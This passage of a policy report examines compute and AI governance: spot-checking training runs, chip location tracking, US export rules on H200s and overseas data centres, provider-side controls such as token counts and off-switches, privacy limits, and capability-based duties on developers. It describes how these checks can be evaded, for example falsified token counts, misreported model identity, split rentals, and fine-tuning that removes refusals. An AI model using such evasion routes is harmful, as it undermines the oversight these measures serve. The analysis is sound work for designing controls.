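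The inspector can repeat a random sample of the run's intervals instead of the whole run. If 50 of 1,000 intervals have false records, the chance that 60 random checks miss all of them is about 0.95^60, or 4.6 per cent. Those checks would repeat 6 per cent of the training, which would cost about $840,000 for the $14 million 10^25 run in the earlier example. But the method can verify only the work that a developer declares. To rule out a secret training run, inspectors would also have to account for how every chip spent its time. Ansari rates these protocols as still needing research.

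Inference would be much quicker to check. An inspector who already has the generated text can feed it to the model all at once, as in prefill, and see whether the model was likely to choose each token. In the earlier H200 example, reading 2,000 tokens was about 200 times as fast as writing them. However, the operator would have to keep its customers' text, which is far more intrusive than reading a power meter.

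### Exact and noisy processors

Repeating a calculation is most useful as a check if a correct repeat gives the same result. On ordinary computers it may not, because they round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs often split a long sum among many arithmetic units, and the order of the additions can vary. In text generation, a tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it.

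Because the LPU's compiler schedules all data movement in advance, a second run with the same program, weights, input and random numbers should match the first exactly. Digital in-memory chips and hard-wired models could be just as repeatable if their designers fix the order of the additions.

Analog arrays cannot reproduce a result exactly, because their noise differs from one reading to the next. In the earlier two-column example, drift alone changed one output from 11 to 10. An inspector comparing the two readings would find a mismatch even though nobody had cheated. The inspector would have to accept any result within a certain range, and a wider range would leave more room for false records. This comparison of the LPU and analog arrays is an inference from how the chips work, not a test result.

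Analog chips would cause fewer problems for checks on training, since nobody yet trains large models on them.

### Traces in published weights

Open-weight models can also contain evidence of the hardware that trained them. Developers start with random weights, and Nvidia's software splits the work of generating them among a chip's processing blocks, so the pattern in the weights depends on the number of blocks. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 have 132 blocks, while the newer Blackwell GPUs have 148 or 152. UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, repeated the process and found patterns that matched Blackwell in several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1.

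The researchers acknowledge that this method cannot show where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The method also depends on a known combination of chip and software, so researchers would have to work out the pattern for each new design.

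### How ready the mechanisms are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor compute, verify claims about it or enforce rules. For some of them, Ansari gave the simple and advanced versions different ratings.

| Rating | What it means | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud records and access controls, workload classification with cooperative customers, coarse power monitoring, trade-data analysis, site inspections, export controls, compute reporting |
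| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, location tracking by software, chip registries, workload classification that resists disguise, attestation with existing security hardware, limits on cluster networks, wider supply-chain controls |
| Requires research and development | Plausible but lacks a working prototype | On-chip meters, proof of training, secure hardware that can vouch for a workload, hardware off-switches and licences |
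| Speculative | No clear way to build it, or no clear political route | Approval of training runs by several governments, network limits built into chips, remote disabling that other countries would accept |

The tools that would provide the strongest evidence for an international agreement are mostly in the third row. Location tracking has advanced since April because Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May. Software-based location tracking now arguably belongs in the first row for cooperative customers.

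Ansari argues that these mechanisms don't have to be tamper-proof. A government laboratory might be able to open and alter a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical. It may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that an inspector can find. The greater danger is that a government could compromise chips during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

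### Moving from one vendor to many

Most of the evidence behind these ratings comes from Nvidia's GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only the last two can prove their identity and configuration cryptographically. The LPU is not on that list. A data centre that mixed GPUs with chips from d-Matrix, Axelera and AMD would need several monitoring systems, or one that all the vendors supported.

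Location checks should transfer most easily to new chip designs, because a landmark server only needs a signed reply, however the chip computes. Reuters reported, citing two sources, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips. The extra circuitry is also small. One of Petrie's security blocks would add less than 0.001 per cent to the roughly 24 billion transistors in an LPU's memory.

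Continuous tracking could require more technology in the device than a periodic delay check, which can use the data centre's existing network. Mike Borza of the chip-software company Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that most real-time tracking methods involve radio or network technology embedded in the device.

Workload classifiers and GPU fingerprints will not transfer to new types of chip until researchers collect measurements from each one, and start-ups may sell too few chips for anyone to do this soon. The Commerce Department could ask exporters to supply typical activity readings for training, prefill and decode with their licence applications. It could also specify a common format for signed replies. Open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which Petrie and colleagues recommend for their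 sealed processor, would save small companies from developing their own.

None of these monitoring methods would work on Huawei's chips inside China without Beijing's cooperation. For those chips, foreign governments would have to rely mainly on trade data and what they can observe from outside, such as data-centre construction and heat. The June text of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department waive the act's requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage against untracked foreign chips.

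## Oversight through cloud providers and developers instead of chips

Most ways of monitoring chips have to be adapted to each new design, but a cloud company's customer records do not. The company knows who signed the contract and how long the machines ran, whether it installed GPUs, LPUs or analog arrays. Governments can also place duties on the companies that host or develop a model. All these measures need an identifiable business to carry them out, so they lose most of their effect once someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine.

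### Customer checks for training and inference

"Know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious payments. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI. Ansari writes that Heim and colleagues later described four jobs these companies could do for a regulator: secure systems, keep records, verify claims and enforce rules.

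This approach suits long training jobs. The 10^25-operation run in the earlier example took 7 million H100-hours and cost $14 million. Before signing such a contract, the provider can identify the customer and its owners and ask what the machines are for. It can then roughly estimate the job's size from its billing records, without seeing the customer's data. Seven million hours at an H100's full 16-bit speed would come to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is an upper limit for anyone training at that precision. A customer could hide the size of a job by dividing it among several providers, but a regulator who collected all their records could add up the parts.

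Inference is harder to check, especially when the provider hosts the model. A customer who rents whole machines to run a model leaves much the same records as one who trains on them. But many customers send requests to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The eight-GPU H200 server described earlier could generate at most about 19,700 tokens per second with a trillion-weight model, enough to handle 3.4 million requests a day if the average answer is 500 tokens long.

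Software sends many of these requests automatically, and the API customer is often a company whose users have no direct contact with the provider. A customer's bill is also a poor guide to danger. The thousand attempts at a hard problem described earlier would cost about $3.40, so a spending limit high enough to spare ordinary customers would not catch a person who needed one dangerous answer.

### Remote users in the January 2026 licences

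The January 2026 rule that opened H200 sales to case-by-case review limits the chips themselves and sets conditions on who may use them remotely. The exporter must describe to the Bureau of Industry and Security the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures for keeping out military users and other prohibited parties. If the buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter must also list any intended remote customers from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Venezuela. The list must include companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

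Another condition requires the exporter to verify that a buyer who rents out the chips will not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose, unless the agency agrees. The condition also applies to the buyer's rental customers. Read literally, it would stop a developer who trained on rented H200s from publishing the weights without permission, because publication transfers them to everyone. It would not cover weights trained elsewhere and only run on the H200s.

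The agency's explanation treats both training and inference as rented infrastructure. This is workable for a data centre with a few large tenants, but it is unclear whether the operator of a hosted chatbot would have to list the companies that send it questions. The exporter also has to rely heavily on the buyer's reports, although the agency reserves the right to check.

These conditions may now apply to few new shipments. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She did not explain why.

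### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies also had the option of renting advanced chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as US controls on China tightened. A 2023 rule barred exports of chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power.

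The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security released on 16 November 2026 covers rentals. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The computing power can be in one data centre or several linked ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The agency will review applications case by case.

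The rule makes the supplier responsible for learning about the data centre's customers. According to the National Law Review, the agency expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's KYC checks, including who owns or controls its customers. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping. The law firm Katten warns suppliers in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the government will presume they know of a prohibited use.

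A supplier also needs a licence when a data centre's customer uses the machines to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). For example, a Singaporean firm could not avoid the rule by renting the chips in its own name and training a model for a Chinese client. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that suppliers and operators may therefore need to know about their customers' customers, but their existing contracts may not let them ask.

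The duties also continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting computing power above the limit to restricted companies, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

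The 12 million limit restricts training much more than inference. It corresponds to about 758 H200s, which would need just over a year to perform 10^25 training operations at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak. The same chips would fill 94 of the eight-GPU servers described above, which by the same ideal calculation could answer about 320 million requests a day, enough for a large public service.

Inference is also easier to divide. Two unconnected data centres can each run a complete copy of a model. If they do not share work or data, they may not count as linked, and a Chinese company could then rent just under the limit from each. The agency could treat a deliberate split as evasion, but it would need records from both operators to detect one.

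The rule also depends partly on chip design. It covers hardware in the export entries 3A090 and 4A090, so a data centre could install large numbers of fast-memory chips below those thresholds without triggering it, unless the agency specifically notified the supplier. Customer checks would work just as well for those chips if the rule required them.

Its legal basis is open to challenge. The agency used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The agency now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rentals, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. In guidance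 from May, the agency (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) had told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had.

Nvidia had reportedly tightened its own terms a week earlier. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that the company's overseas rental partners faced a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota. Unlike the fixed federal limit, this quota scales with a partner's size. If it applies to chips, a partner with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the number that triggers the federal rule. A partner with 500 H200s would be below the federal limit but could rent at most 245 to Chinese customers. Nvidia can also change its policy without public notice, and the policy does not bind its competitors.

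### Controls applied while a model runs

A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, and it can also measure, filter or refuse each request. Ansari's September 2026 study, *Beyond Training*, sorts twenty such mechanisms by how ready they are, using the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable (15) | Token counts; separate counts of reasoning and cached tokens; records of the serving region; customer identity and request tracing; signed records of agents' tool use; reports of capability tests; logs of retrieved sources; readable reasoning; access control for each customer; output filters; limits on where a model runs; rate limits; permission rules for agents; isolation of the tools agents use; off-switches |
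| Near-term (2) | Logs of which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses; proof that a model ran inside a protected part of a processor |
| Requires research and development (2) | Mathematical proofs that a given model produced an output; hardware-backed certificates for each output |
| Speculative (1) | Energy measurements for each request |

"Currently deployable" means that at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology, even if a regulator could not rely on the result. For example, a provider's regional records show where it accepted and routed a request, which may differ from where the chip was. Companies report the results of their own capability tests, and nobody independent has to confirm them.

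A second person re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. They rated the other two, signed agent records and readable reasoning, one step more cautiously, which would reduce the number of deployable mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Ansari acknowledges that seven items are too few to make either figure precise.

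Ansari then asks whom each mechanism could stop. The possible adversaries are the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the end user, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds an agent around it, each at three levels of capability. Pairing these twelve cases with the twenty mechanisms gives 240 combinations, of which 154 are applicable. Ansari rates the mechanism adequate in 38 of those 154, about a quarter.

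Token counts, identity checks and off-switches all depend on the deployer, so none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A state that wanted to hide its use could falsify the counts and not use the off-switch. These controls work much better against an ordinary customer of an honest company, who cannot edit the company's records, though the customer can still stay below a rate limit by dividing requests between many accounts.

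Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, but not a separate output filter or rate limit on the provider's platform. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on a private machine can remove the internal safeguards and never encounters the external ones. Ansari's ratings cover commercial providers but not private machines, which Ansari treats as a gap.

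### When one kind of control can replace another

Hardware measures and inference-stage measures sometimes do the same job. Ansari's "conditional substitution principle" is an attempt to identify when they give a regulator comparable coverage. It also concerns when oversight of training fails and controls on the running model have to take over. To find substitutes, Ansari compares the mechanisms in *Beyond Training* with those in the earlier hardware survey.

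A regulator could, for example, measure a customer's use of computing power with a meter on the chip or from the provider's token counts. If a customer generates a billion tokens with a model that uses 32 billion weights per token, at two operations per weight, the customer has used about 6.4 × 10^19 operations. The calculation is the same for a GPU, an LPU or an analog array, so token counts are the more convenient measure as chip designs become more varied.

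But the token count can replace the meter only if the provider hosts the model, counts tokens honestly and identifies the model correctly. If a provider reported a model with 32 billion active weights but ran one with 320 billion, it would understate the operations tenfold. Detecting this would require proof of which model ran, and the most practical ways to get that proof rely on security features in the processor. Nvidia offers such features on the H100 and B200, but none of the four providers makes them available through its API.

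Neither measure helps much with a private computer that has no meter and no provider. Chip monitoring can't fully replace these measures either, since a location check on a chip can support an export rule but can't filter out a model's dangerous answers.

### The privacy objection

Ansari cites work by Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy obstacles to compute governance and argues that they are greater for inference than for training. Inference records can include a person's medical questions, legal problems or political opinions, not just information about one company's project. Ansari also argues that the law on monitoring inference is less developed than the technology.

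How much a regulator learns depends on what the provider keeps. By default, OpenAI stores its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but approved customers can exclude their content from the logs or opt out of data retention entirely. Google keeps such logs for 90 days under its standard terms and for 60 days under special terms for certain powerful models. A law that required every provider to keep all requests for years would end those privacy options and create a valuable target for thieves and intelligence agencies.

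Providers could give regulators only token counts and account details, which would be much less intrusive than sharing the text of conversations. Those records could reveal a customer running 10,000 conversations at once, but they would not distinguish a chemistry student from someone planning an attack. Telling them apart requires examining the text, at least by machine. If a filter wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, a server handling 3.4 million requests a day would produce 3,400 false alarms daily, and someone would have to read them or rely on the filter alone.

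Close monitoring also gives cloud users a reason to move their work to local machines. A law firm or hospital may do so for legitimate reasons, but a malicious user can too. The strongest case is for limited monitoring, in which providers routinely keep usage totals, let automated filters check content, and disclose text to officials only under a legal order. Protected processors might eventually let a provider prove which model it ran without revealing the conversation.

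### Duties based on money or tested capability

Laws can also regulate developers, whatever chips they use. California's SB 53 does this only in part, because its heavier duties for high-revenue developers apply only above its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The law doesn't cover a company whose models all stay below that threshold, however high its revenue, and New York's law will have the same gap.

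A separate revenue trigger would close that gap. Companies already keep accounts that officials can audit, and a new memory design does not change them. But revenue can come from groceries or advertising rather than AI, so the test would also need some evidence of serious AI development.

Annual spending on AI research would be a closer match. It would include experiments, failed training runs and the inference used to produce training data, some of which compute thresholds leave out. It would also be less sensitive to chip prices than a test based on the cost of one training run, since a company may respond to cheaper computing power by buying more of it. Companies could try to move costs to affiliates or relabel them, so the law would have to define research spending carefully.

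The table compares California's law with two simple alternatives, for four invented developers and one user.

| Case | California's SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million alone | Capability test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion company, model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered, heavier duties | Covered | Covered if the model passes the test's danger level |
| $100 million start-up, model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered, lighter duties | Not covered | Same |
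| $20 billion company, distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations | Not covered | Covered | Same |
| $50 million laboratory, efficient open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Same |
| Person running that laboratory's model at home | Not covered | Not covered | No duty on the user |

The fourth case is the strongest argument for a capability test. A small developer can publish a model that is cheap to run and close to the frontier, and the developer's size and finances would not attract attention. Ansari describes several proposals for assessing capability more directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues would classify general-purpose models under the EU Act by their performance in four areas of cognition, and Watson would weigh several sources of capability together instead of relying on compute.

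Deciding which models to test is difficult. The EU Act already lets the Commission act on evidence of capability, but Caputo questioned how the EU's AI Office would divide its limited staff among the models that might qualify. He expected officials to fall back on the compute threshold, which gives them a definite cutoff, or on their general knowledge of a few leading companies.

Requiring developers to run a standard set of tests themselves would spread the work, but officials would have to rely on the developers' reports. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that legislators make some duties apply only once AI automation brings the cost of compliance below a set level. This could suit small developers, but a dangerous model might appear before testing became cheap enough for the duties to apply.

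For open-weight models, the developer's duties have to take effect before release. The United States briefly adopted another approach, an export control on model weights (classification 4E091), but Holland & Knight report that the November rule removed it. According to Caputo, that control was part of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule and applied to closed weights anyway.

A test before release should also cover what others can do with the weights afterwards. A model that refuses every dangerous request during testing may answer them after a few days of fine-tuning, and someone who fine-tunes it at home is unlikely to report the result. Testers would therefore have to fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and give it tools before judging how dangerous it is. That would make the test slower and more expensive, and it would still apply only to developers subject to the law.
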